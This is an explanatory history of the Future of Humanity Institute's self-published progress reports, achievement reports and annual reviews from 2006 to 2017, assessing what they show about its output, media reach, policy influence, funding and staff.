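# The Future of Humanity Institute's achievement reports and annual reviews, 2008–2016

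## The institute and the reports it published

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's long-term future and the technologies that might change what human beings are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Between 2006 and early 2017, FHI published reports on its own work. Some were long lists of papers and talks, and one was three sentences long. They are the nearest thing to a running record of the institute's work, and at least one donor used them to decide where to give money.

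### Oxford, 2005–2024

The founding money for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist whose gift to Oxford also created the James Martin 21st Century School, renamed the Oxford Martin School in 2010. Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI as a researcher in January 2006 and became its historian, thought the most surprising thing about the institute was that it ever started (*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024). Academic funders like prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these. Martin funded it anyway, with a first commitment of three years, and argued for it on visits to Oxford. The institute wrote on its first web page, which was still under construction, that it hoped to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects".

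FHI belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. It shared offices in its first years with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre for applied ethics, and stayed in the same building until 2021. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and late in 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

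### The reports in order

Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice started. Each document's minimum length is the highest page number that the chronology cites for it.

| Document | Period covered | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reports, issues 1–4 | The preceding months | April, July and October 2006; April 2007 | At least 2 pages (issue 4) |
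| Achievements report | November 2005 to July 2007 | 18 July 2007 | At least 74 pages |
| Annual report | October 2008 to September 2009 | Probably autumn 2009 | At least 23 pages |
| Achievements report | 2008–2010 | Probably August 2010 or soon after | Unknown |
| Notice on 2014 | 2014 | 8 January 2015 | Three sentences |
| Quarterly updates | April–June and July–September 2016 | 2016 | About a page (summer issue) |
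| Annual Review 2016 | 2016 | 25 January 2017 | Seven pages |

FHI first reported on its work in a newsletter. The first three issues were titled "Bimonthly Progress Report" but came out three months apart. The fourth followed six months later, without "Bimonthly" in its title. In the first issue, Bostrom described an "opportunistic research agenda", meaning that FHI would pick questions that were open to analysis and whose answers would most help humanity steer its future. In his speech at the institute's welcome event, reported in the third issue, he named three lines of work: human enhancement (using technology to raise human abilities above their normal level), global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very large questions.

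The achievements report of July 2007 was much bigger and catalogued publications, workshops and side projects. It also included plans, as Timelines Wiki cites page 74 for a workshop on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential) that Bostrom and a colleague organised for autumn 2007, some months after the report's date. When the report came out, FHI was about two years into its initial three. The School was presumably its most important reader, though no surviving account names an audience.

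FHI's annual report for October 2008 to September 2009 took a more conventional form, covering one year in one document. Page 23 lists the year's gifts, from three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation, so FHI probably wrote the report partly for donors. Timelines Wiki tentatively dates its publication to September 2009, which seems slightly early, since the year it covers ended on the last day of that month.

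FHI then returned to the catalogue format for its 2008–2010 achievements report, which has entries for workshops, donations and websites that members maintained. One of these websites was Bostrom's site on the simulation argument (the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation), which he had registered in 2001, four years before FHI existed. The report also covers all twelve months of the annual report, so adding the two reports' totals would count those months twice. Neither achievements report covers the last five months of 2007.

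Kaj Sotala (2011) used the 2008–2010 report in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* to compare FHI with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US non-profit working on AI risk. Sotala wanted to know which of the two made better use of his donations, so he compared only their concrete output and ignored money raised and staff hired.

The next item is a notice on 2014, which the Future of Humanity Institute posted on its website in January 2015. It reads more like a thank-you note to supporters than a report. The first sentence counts publications and media pieces, and the second names Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the highlight of the year. In the third, the institute tells supporters that it hopes for equally successful years "with your support".

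Regular reporting resumed in 2016. The summer update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016) covered talks, workshops, papers and new hires from April to June, with links to the outputs the institute found most interesting. The autumn update is known mainly from a summary in the institute's news listing. The summary covers three new papers, several conferences, four interns, a summer research fellow, and the hiring of the philosopher William MacAskill, which the summer update had already announced.

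The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* drew on these updates and in places repeated them almost word for word. It has sections on four research areas: AI safety (technical research on making AI systems do what people intend), AI strategy (how governments and companies should handle advanced AI), biotechnology safety, and macrostrategy, FHI's term for research on how present actions affect the very long-term future. Shorter sections cover outside engagement, fundraising, staff and plans. FHI published the review as a PDF and a web page, but its thanks to a named donor and its mention of becoming "even more impactful" suggest that it was written with funders in mind. FHI continued the quarterly updates afterwards, with one on the first three months of 2017 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017).

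### Dating the 2008–2010 report

Timelines Wiki dates this report to 2010 but marks the year as likely rather than certain. The report is said to describe Eric Mandelbaum, a postdoctoral fellow who joined in June 2010, as two months into the job, which would put the writing at around August. That estimate depends on the accuracy of a second-hand quotation. The Internet Archive captured the file on 16 May 2011, which gives a firmer latest date.

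A mirrored copy of Wikipedia's article *Future of Humanity Institute* cites the "Achievements Report: 2008-2010" with the date 18 July 2007, which cannot be right because the report covers later years. That is the date of the earlier achievements report, and an editor most likely copied it from one citation to the other.

If the report dates from August 2010, it cannot cover the whole period given in its title, which includes the last four months of that year.

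### The missing years

FHI's only account of its own work covering the period from about September 2010 to the end of 2015 is the three sentences about 2014. Nobody seems to have found a full report for any year from 2011 to 2015.

FHI planned to release a new achievements report, but none has been found. In November 2012 John Maxwell IV, a donor-minded member of the forum LessWrong, published *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, based on correspondence with two FHI staff, including the administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to a passage quoted on Timelines Wiki, Ó hÉigeartaigh was "working overtime to cover a missing administrative staff member" but planned to release the report within a few months.

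The overtime is probably most of the explanation, since a retrospective report is easy to put off under that workload. By April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was managing much of FHI's daily business while also helping to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to call notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014). Sandberg remembered him as the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford–Cambridge bus.

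This is a pity, because the institute changed most in these years. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, began a collaboration with the insurer Amlin in 2013, and saw *Superintelligence* become a bestseller in 2014. News posts and outsiders' notes cover some of this, and Sandberg's history covers more, but with a decade of hindsight. It is hard to know what FHI itself would have picked out at, say, the end of 2012.

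A new search found no FHI review of 2015. The closest substitute is the Oxford Martin School's *2015 a year in review*, a month-by-month list for the whole School that includes Bostrom's European Research Council grant under August.

SIAI, in contrast, reported more on its work over time. In 2011 it had no equivalent of FHI's report, so Sotala had to piece together its achievements from its blog. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and then published yearly reviews. *2015 in review* (Malo 2016) covered research, outreach and fundraising, and referred to earlier reviews of 2013 and 2014. MIRI therefore has a review for each year from 2013 to 2015, while FHI has three sentences in total for the same period. One possible reason is that MIRI depended on public donations, while most of FHI's money in this period came from the School and Amlin, which could ask for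 an account in private.

### What a report on oneself is good for

A self-published report is good evidence for simple facts, such as that a workshop took place, that a researcher joined, or that a paper exists. Outsiders can check many of these facts, and FHI had little to gain by inventing them.

The reports are also decent evidence of what FHI valued. Both the summer update and the *Annual Review 2016* mentioned that two co-founders of the AI company DeepMind had pinned tweets about *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on AI systems that people can switch off without the systems learning to resist. Most philosophy departments would not report a pinned tweet, but FHI presumably did so because it wanted to reach the people running AI companies.

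The quality of the work is harder to judge. FHI called its papers with DeepMind "internationally recognized", but it was praising its own staff. Sotala instead used citation counts from Google Scholar, and warned that they include self-citations. Publication lists and citation counts also miss things that insiders knew. Looking back at the output of 2005–2007, Sandberg conceded that a fair amount of it might have been done to satisfy grants rather than because it mattered to the institute's mission.

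Claims about effect are even weaker. In the Annual Review, FHI wrote that its staff had presented "top funding ideas" for improving the long-term future to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency, and that some of the ideas "have already been adopted". The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot test it because FHI did not name the ideas or who adopted them.

Work described as in progress also warrants caution. In the same review, FHI announced that the philosopher Toby Ord's paper on lessons from the atomic bomb was forthcoming in a journal. The bibliography that FHI posted when it closed lists the paper with the date 2022.

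The Annual Review has a section on plans but none on failures. It names three people who left but does not say why. The 2024 closing statement blames "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty. Timelines Wiki also points to the controversy over an offensive email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. The closing statement does not mention this controversy, and neither source gives the Faculty's account.

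Sandberg's history is franker than the earlier reports. It includes a chapter on where FHI failed, and Sandberg had no further grant to win for the institute. But it is still an insider's account, and Sandberg warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. Its agreement with the earlier reports is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than an outsider's agreement would be.

### Where the originals are

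When FHI closed, it kept its technical reports online in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, which includes the final report but not the annual and achievements reports. Oxford's research archive also holds the final report, with the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) as publisher and a deposit date of 12 April 2024, four days before the closure.

The 2014 notice, the summer 2016 update and the Annual Review 2016 survive in full as pages from FHI's old website. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, little seemed to be left on the live site by the day after the closure, so the Internet Archive's snapshots are the safer place to look. They are also the only known copies of the older documents. Timelines Wiki lists captures of the 2005–07 report (captured in September 2011), the 2008–09 report (April 2012), the 2008–2010 report (May 2011) and all four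 newsletters.

Most of the figures in circulation from those three older reports are second-hand. Sandberg quoted the first report, and donors and chroniclers quoted the other two. The figures may therefore contain copying errors, like the one that dated a report on 2010 to 2007.

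## What the reports counted: publications, policy advice and media coverage

By its own counts, FHI published most in its earliest years. Sandberg, citing the first achievements report, says it produced 40 journal papers (nearly two a month), 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books from November 2005 to July 2007. It also had 20 reprints and translations, and another 32 papers in preparation. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom at the time.

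The 2008–2010 figures below are far higher than any later count, but FHI counted slightly different things each time. They are also second-hand, taken from Sotala's summary of the 2008–2010 report.

| Period | What FHI counted |
|---|---|
| November 2005 to July 2007 | 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books |
| 2008–2010 | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters, 3 highlighted books, 95 talks |
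| 2014 | "Over 20" publications and policy reports |
| 2016 | No total |

The drop from 40 journal papers to 22 may not mean that FHI published less, because the 22 are the articles it chose to highlight and Sotala gave no figure for the rest. The three books include only one new title. Two are the hardcover and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, and the third is a paperback of *Anthropic Bias*, which Bostrom first published in 2002. FHI's earlier report had listed reprints on a separate line.

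The length of the second period is unclear. The title suggests three years, but in a passage that Sotala quoted, FHI referred to "the two-year period", so the count may have begun only in the second half of 2008. That might explain why the highlighted books don't include *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection that Sandberg considered one of the institute's key early achievements.

For 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave a combined figure for papers and policy reports. It gave no figure for 2016, and the total depends on what one counts. In its review of that year, FHI described about 25 papers, reports and books, of which roughly 14 had been published by December. The others were accepted, submitted or unfinished, or FHI did not give their status. One of the 14 is *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. FHI's associates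 were academics it did not pay, and Hanson's salary came from George Mason University. Crediting FHI with the book is reasonable, but it means that the institute could raise its output by adding associates.

So the reports cannot settle whether FHI became more or less productive. They do establish that a very small group published a lot.

### Sotala's comparison with SIAI

In September 2011 Sotala looked up the 22 highlighted articles on Google Scholar to find out whether anyone was using this work, and found 59 citations in total. *Cognitive Enhancement*, in which Bostrom and Sandberg discussed the ethics of improving people's mental abilities, had 39 of them. It had also had extra time to be cited, because Bostrom had posted a draft in 2006, three years before the journal published it. *Probing the Improbable*, on estimating the risk of very unlikely disasters, came second with 5. The other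 20 articles had 15 citations between them.

Sotala then added a 2008 technical report that FHI had left off its list, a roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) with 15 citations. The total was 35 citations, including the roadmap but excluding *Cognitive Enhancement*. *Human Enhancement* had another 22. Sotala ignored citations of *Anthropic Bias* because the book was much older.

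SIAI had 15 papers from the same three years, which had been cited once in total. But Sotala did not think that papers were SIAI's main product. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, about a million words of essays on rationality, and Sotala thought these might matter more than all the articles from both institutes. The forum LessWrong, founded in 2009, had received over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. Both organisations claimed credit for it, but Sotala credited SIAI because he was unsure what FHI had contributed. Carl Shulman, a commenter who knew both groups, answered that FHI's contribution was mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's blogging. SIAI had also held a large public conference, the Singularity Summit, in each of the three years, while FHI had held three smaller academic events. Sotala did not count SIAI's talks and media appearances, but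 he judged from a quick look that FHI had far more.

He found it "hard to say" which organisation deserved his money, partly because SIAI was changing so quickly. But FHI's accomplishments seemed "a lot more impressive overall", which suggested that it might be the better choice, though it was less focused on AI. He added that a fair comparison would also have to account for the two groups' incomes.

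Sotala himself noted that papers from 2010 had hardly had time to attract citations. This affects both organisations, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it does mean that the counts are weak evidence of how influential the papers would become.

David Althaus, another commenter, made the more damaging point that several of FHI's people did not seem to work on existential risk, so the total could mislead a donor who cared about that risk. His example was Eric Mandelbaum, the postdoctoral fellow, who had written about John Locke's answer to a puzzle in the philosophy of perception. In reply, Sotala quoted an earlier comment by Bostrom, who blamed the spread of topics on a lack of unrestricted funds (money that an institute may spend as it chooses), which meant FHI had to seek academic grants that required less relevant work. That is a good explanation, but it supports Althaus's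 point. So do Sotala's own data, since two-thirds of the citations went to a paper on enhancement.

Others thought Sotala had undervalued writing outside journals. One asked whether *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, should count. An anonymous commenter replied that people can cite academic papers and be taken seriously, but admitted that citations are easier to count than converts. Later evidence supports counting the fan fiction, at least as publicity. Reviewing its work in 2014, MIRI, as SIAI was then called, called the story "a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

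Commenters also disagreed about events. One considered the Singularity Summits much more successful than FHI's conferences, and another answered that a public show and an academic meeting have different purposes. A third objected to counting SIAI's 27 visiting fellows, because visitors are an input and could have "twiddled their thumbs all day". The same objection applies to the distinguished visitors FHI listed in its report, such as the philosopher David Chalmers.

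A SIAI employee, posting as lukeprog, wrote that he knew of no other philosophy research institute that had published so much original and important work so quickly. He was an ally of FHI, but his own employer fared worse in the comparison between the two.

### Media coverage

FHI's media figures rise much faster than anything else it reported. In the report for 2008–2010, Sotala found some 100 media appearances since January 2009, or about 60 a year if FHI wrote the report in August 2010. In its notice on 2014, FHI reported over 1,000 media pieces about its research. For 2016 it reported around 2,500 mentions, based on Google News.

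| | 2009–10 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's media figure, per year | About 60 appearances | Over 1,000 pieces | Around 2,500 mentions |
| Google Scholar mentions of FHI | 50 (in 2010) | 113 | 177 |

The reported figures rose about fortyfold in six or seven years, but this almost certainly overstates the growth in coverage because it compares appearances with mentions. An appearance presumably means that an FHI researcher gave an interview or went on air, and the examples range from BBC television to Slovenian radio. A mention can be any article that contains the institute's name, so one interview may lead to dozens of mentions if other outlets pick it up.

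FHI reported that over a hundred media articles had mentioned *Safely Interruptible Agents*, its 2016 paper with DeepMind. That count is comparable to the whole institute's total media appearances over those 20 months, but articles and appearances are different measures. Counted as appearances, the paper's coverage might have added only a few interviews.

A Google News search can return several copies of the same agency story, and the number of sites that Google covers changes over time. FHI did not say what it had searched for. The one example it gave was Barack Obama's discussion of Bostrom's work in an interview with *Wired*, which leaves it unclear whether FHI was counting mentions of the institute or of Bostrom. FHI also did not say where the 2014 figure came from.

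Many media mentions are also trivial. Shulman said in the 2011 discussion that a fair amount of FHI's press consisted of a quote on "some fairly peripheral issue".

The Google Scholar figures in the table are more reliable, because Timelines Wiki counted every year with the same phrase on the same day in December 2021. They include FHI's own papers, which carry its name, but they do so for every year. By this measure, scholarly attention grew about three and a half times between 2010 and 2016. Press coverage may well have grown faster, since FHI had a bestseller in 2014, but no consistent count of it exists.

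### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Google Scholar mentions of FHI rose from 50 in 2010 to 95 in 2013 and 177 in 2016, nearly doubling in each three-year period. Growth was no faster in the second period, although Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. These figures may not fully reflect the book's influence, because academic publishing is slow and a scholar can cite the book without naming the institute.

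The press was also interested in Bostrom before 2014. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a University of Oxford case study for the UK's national assessment of university research, reported that an article about his work was the most-read story on the BBC News website one day in April 2013, with 1.2 million readers. It also reported that a long interview in *The Atlantic* had received over half a million reads. Oxford had reason to pick flattering numbers, but a BBC correspondent supplied written testimony for the BBC figure.

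AI received more attention in 2014. The best evidence comes from MIRI, because it gave most of the credit to others. MIRI had cut back its own outreach that year, yet found that public outreach about its core concerns had "massively increased". It named *Superintelligence* first, as the best available summary of the problem that MIRI existed to solve. It also credited the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk for bringing the subject to the media's attention, along with two new organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute. According to MIRI, it was largely as a result of these efforts that the website Edge.org devoted its widely read annual question for 2015 to long-term risks from AI.

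MIRI shared Bostrom's views and hosted him at Berkeley on his book tour, so it was not a neutral source. But its account supports FHI's claim that the book "opened a broader discussion", and it also shows that FHI had a lot of help. Interest lasted beyond the year of publication, and *The New Yorker* ran a long profile of Bostrom in November 2015, which FHI announced on its website.

### Advice to governments and companies

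For 2008–2010, FHI highlighted 23 groups or events to which Bostrom or Sandberg had given policy advice. Sotala's summary names eight of them, including the UK Home Office, the World Economic Forum and a Swedish institute for disease control. But "policy" only loosely describes advice to some of the others, such as the trading firm Jane Street Capital and the insurer If.

FHI gave no total for 2016, but its list of outside contacts includes about a dozen government and UN bodies, with several more elsewhere in the review. The Singapore prime minister's office and IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, appear for both periods. The newer names include the UK prime minister's office, the Finnish foreign ministry and the US Department of Defense. More of FHI's staff were also involved. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the UK Parliament and Niel Bowerman to the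 European Parliament, and Toby Ord met senior officials at the UK's Department for International Development.

This looks like real growth in access to governments, although the two lists include different kinds of activity. The 2016 list includes guests FHI hosted, whom it did not necessarily advise, and a response to a White House request for information.

Neither list shows whether anybody acted on the advice. Oxford tried to trace the effects in its case study, with mixed results. Bostrom advised a 2009 meeting on biomedical risk, and the Royal Society published a report from it. The report went to a US presidential commission on bioethics, which cited Bostrom several times at a meeting. Oxford quoted the commission's closing summary, which called the day "rich in input", a polite remark that doesn't show a change in policy. The insurer Amlin provided a firmer result. Bostrom advised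 it in 2010, and it later paid for joint research with FHI.

### The UK commission on AI

FHI wrote in its 2016 review that Cotton-Barratt had given evidence to a House of Commons committee, and that the committee had drawn on FHI's evidence in calling for a standing commission on AI. It added that the government had announced in January 2017 that it would create one.

FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project (a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism) sent the Science and Technology Committee a joint submission. It proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, modelled on the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that Cotton-Barratt appeared in person on 24 May 2016. He told the MPs that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions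 about AI, and that the rules they made now should still work if the technology became far more powerful. He also described the UK as "world-leading" in research on these questions, with "the intellectual leadership".

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on any regulation that was needed. The MPs cited the joint submission in the discussion leading up to this proposal, and they cited Cotton-Barratt repeatedly. Their conclusion that the UK is "world-leading" and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership" is very close to what he had told them, a clear sign that his evidence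 influenced the report.

The idea also had other sources. Geoff Mulgan, the head of the innovation charity Nesta, had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened, and the MPs cited him alongside FHI. A campaign group, Future Advocacy, also made the Warnock comparison in writing. At the May hearing, Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, recommended Warnock's inquiry as a model before Cotton-Barratt spoke. FHI's review did not mention Mulgan, Future Advocacy or Jennings.

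The last part of the claim is the weakest. The UK Parliament's publication list, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, dates the government's reply to 16 January 2017. The Royal Society (2017) commented the next day, welcoming the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation for AI, but did not mention a commission. That would be a strange omission if ministers had just promised to create a new national body on AI. FHI may have read a vague expression of support as a commitment.

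The government commissioned a review of the AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, which appeared in October 2017. By the summer of 2018 it was relying on an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, rather than a standing commission at the Turing Institute. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) lists the three bodies.

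The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came closest to what the MPs had wanted and covered a good part of it. The UK Government planned for it to consult the public, companies and regulators, and to commission research on the effects of data and AI. But by then ministers had also heard from Hall and Pesenti and from a House of Lords committee, so FHI probably contributed little to the outcome. Progress was also slow. In November 2018 a minister told the Lords that the government had announced who would chair the AI Council but had not yet set it up, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

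## Money and staff

FHI's annual budget grew about fivefold in its first decade, from £203,665 in 2005–06 to around £1 million in 2016. Its first achievements report included budget tables, but FHI published much less about its finances afterwards. It wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told his FHI colleague Nick Beckstead that the funders had asked it not to keep them online. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) notes that individuals could get copies on request.

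### The early budgets

Readers commenting on Sotala's comparison copied the early figures from FHI's reports. FHI's budget rose to £263,113 for the year to November 2007, but its "actual expenditure" that year was £135,815. One reader wondered whether FHI could make use of more money.

The dates probably explain much of this underspend. FHI published the report in July 2007, four months before the budget year ended, so it could only have counted eight months of spending. Eight months' share of the budget is about £175,000, which would put FHI about £40,000 under budget rather than £127,000.

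For 2008–09, FHI listed its donations but not its total income. The donations came to £230,987: £161,308, £9,392 and £13,435 from three philanthropists, £46,072 from the Bright Horizons Foundation, and £780 from other donors. FHI also wrote that roughly half its budget came from the James Martin 21st Century School and half from "a few visionary philanthropists". A reader doubled the donations on that basis to estimate the total budget at about £462,000, or $711,000.

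This method is crude. If donors supplied between 45 and 55 per cent, the total could be from £420,000 to £513,000. One person also gave 70 per cent of the donated money, and may have meant it to last more than a year. As a rough check, the School's core funding was £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg's history, or about £186,000 a year if the School spread it evenly. Adding that to the donations gives £417,000, so the reader's estimate is probably a little high. SIAI's revenue in 2009 was $628,000, so FHI's stronger publication record did not come from a vastly bigger budget.

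The same reader then estimated a salary bill of £180,000, using the salaries in the 2007 tables (about £50,000 for Bostrom, £45,000 for a research fellow and £20,000 for a project officer), and could not account for the remaining £280,000. Carl Shulman answered that the university and the department charged FHI for facilities, perhaps including a high rent, and took a cut of many grants. FHI also had to pay for conferences, travel, pension contributions and payroll taxes.

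Ó hÉigeartaigh's figures from 2014 partly support Shulman. A researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year for salary, pension, insurance, rent and bare essentials, including £8,000 paid to the university for infrastructure. With travel, events and a share of the administration, the cost was around £77,000. Even at the higher figure, Bostrom and three researchers would have cost about £308,000, so overheads probably account for less than half of the missing £280,000. FHI may have been saving the rest for later years, or the estimate of the total may have been too high.

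### Where the money came from

In a footnote, Sandberg lists the main sources of income up to 2016 as the School (60 per cent), the insurer Amlin (20 per cent) and private donors (20 per cent). The shares in the table are calculated from his sums.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The School: founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 31% |
| The School: future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 29% |
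| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 22% |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76m | 18% |

The split is therefore right, allowing for rounding. Sandberg also mentions £225,000 that a private donor added to the technology programme, and it is unclear whether the £760,000 includes this sum. If it doesn't, the School's share falls to 57 per cent and the donors' share rises to 22 per cent, which still round to the same split.

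The split omits ENHANCE, the EU-funded project on human enhancement that was FHI's first major project, and two large awards from 2015: $1.8m from the Future of Life Institute and €2m from the European Research Council. Anyone who read only the split would think that FHI had never won a competitive research grant. The two 2015 awards were together worth roughly £2.5m at the time, about as much as the School gave in total, and including them would cut the School's share to below 40 per cent. Sandberg may have excluded them because FHI would spend most of the money after 2016, and he does describe both elsewhere.

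### From grant to grant

According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School's direct funding ended in 2012, though its technology programme continued. By that November, FHI was short of money. In *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Maxwell reported that FHI was paying two researchers, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, from "non-assigned" funds until it could find grants for them. Armstrong called the prospects for academic funding "a bit iffy", while Ó hÉigeartaigh was more hopeful.

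Amlin's money arrived the next year. In *Donating to MIRI vs. FHI vs. CEA vs. CFAR*, a forum discussion Chris Hallquist started in December 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that FHI had been "heavily dependent" on the deal. One grant had ended, the application for a follow-on grant had failed, and without Amlin FHI would have struggled to keep key researchers. He also thought that work on a mainstream risk would gain FHI academic credibility. He liked that the money did not come at the expense of other groups working on existential risk, as he preferred funding from "companies that sponsor rugby teams when they're not sponsoring FHI".

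Donors asked several times what FHI would do with more money. In 2011 Shulman answered that it wanted to hire researchers, at about $200,000 for a two-year post. By the end of 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh had a rough list of priorities that began with a reserve to keep people on between grants, which FHI had used up on Armstrong and Sandberg. The list continued with projects that academic funders would not usually pay for, such as thesis prizes, then core staff and a research assistant, and finally new researchers. His own job explains this order, since in the previous year he had been FHI's staff manager, fundraiser, communications manager, administrator, conference organiser and general project manager, as well as a researcher.

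In April 2014 he gave Beckstead a more detailed answer:

- With about £60,000, FHI might add to its reserves, fund more prizes and fly in interested journalists.
- With about £600,000, it might hire a project manager, extend researchers' contracts, or release them from funders' constraints. It also needed to replace the grant that paid Bostrom's own salary, which ended in August 2015.
- With about £3m, it might set up a joint programme with its sister centre in Cambridge and study particular risks, such as nuclear war, in great depth.

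FHI's budget was then about £700,000 a year. More than 80 per cent came from two projects. The second ended in April 2016, and FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that. Its reserves and general funds totalled about £100,000, or seven weeks' spending.

The shortage had already kept FHI from hiring some researchers. It had advertised one post in late 2012 and found four applicants it wanted, but could pay only one. Beckstead suspected he had been one of the people FHI couldn't afford, and said so in the questions he sent before the call.

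All this comes from people who were asking for money, or who worked with them. In September 2014, Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher, made another appeal in *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money*, warning that belonging to Oxford did not guarantee funding or stability. The executive director of MIRI replied that he agreed, which is decent evidence that the need was real, because MIRI was competing for many of the same donors.

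### New money after 2014

The first big award came in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended grant of $1.5m to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. It also lists projects led by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans. FHI had to share the $1.5m because the centre was joint with Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Sandberg's total of $1.8m presumably counts the whole grant, so it probably overstates what FHI received.

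In August Bostrom won the European Research Council grant. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes the grant as paying for a search for a better rule than the "precautionary principle". The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, names three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology that could also be used for harm, and automation and machine intelligence. The grant was restricted, so FHI had to spend it on the project it had proposed and could not simply use it to cover a gap in somebody else's salary. Ó hÉigeartaigh valued even small amounts of unrestricted money so highly because it could cover such gaps.

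For 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute reported £1.4m in "new pledged funding". Pledged money may arrive over several years, depend on conditions or be restricted to particular uses. The review's example is an offer from a donor, Luke Ding, to pay William MacAskill's full salary for five years. Ding also offered to pay the philosopher Hilary Greaves for four years from mid-2017, but only if FHI could not raise the money elsewhere. At the 2014 cost of a researcher, MacAskill's five years would come to between £275,000 and £385,000.

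FHI did not say whether the £1.4m included Ding's offer or how many years it covered, so the figure can't be treated as one year's income. FHI also won a share of a Leverhulme Trust grant for the new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but did not say how large its share was.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Two months after FHI published its review, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving FHI £1,620,452 in general support. FHI planned to put £1m of this into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. Its income and spending were each around £1m a year, so the reserves would last about sixteen months instead of four. FHI could then make job offers without waiting for a grant decision.

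Beckstead, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. He considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output so far. He also thought the researchers had breadth and philosophical sophistication, and he valued the collaboration with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about advanced AI.

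Open Philanthropy also had four reservations:

- Junior researchers worked without much guidance from a senior figure, and might have chosen or carried out projects better with more.
- Much of the most important work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding, so extra money might produce much less than a proportional gain.
- FHI had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy".
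- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, though recent hires might help.

The third is striking given that FHI had just listed its contacts with governments at length in the Annual Review. The second seems the most serious, since it is an argument against giving FHI any more money. It applies less to this grant than it might seem, because over 60 per cent went into reserves, which would help FHI keep its existing researchers.

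According to Timelines Wiki, Beckstead had worked at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014, and FHI staff reviewed the grant page before Open Philanthropy published it. His praise should therefore count for a bit less, while his reservations are more credible. FHI had published no similar reservations in its own review.

### Staff numbers

FHI gave headcounts on several occasions but changed who it was counting.

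| Date | Number | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About half of the two years to mid-2010 | 2 | Research staff, including Bostrom |
| 2011 | 4 or 5 | Staff |
| December 2013 | 13 | Staff, but not 3 active collaborators |
| April 2014 | 12 | Paid staff, but not 4 research associates |
| End of 2016 | Around 24 | Research staff, associates and support staff |

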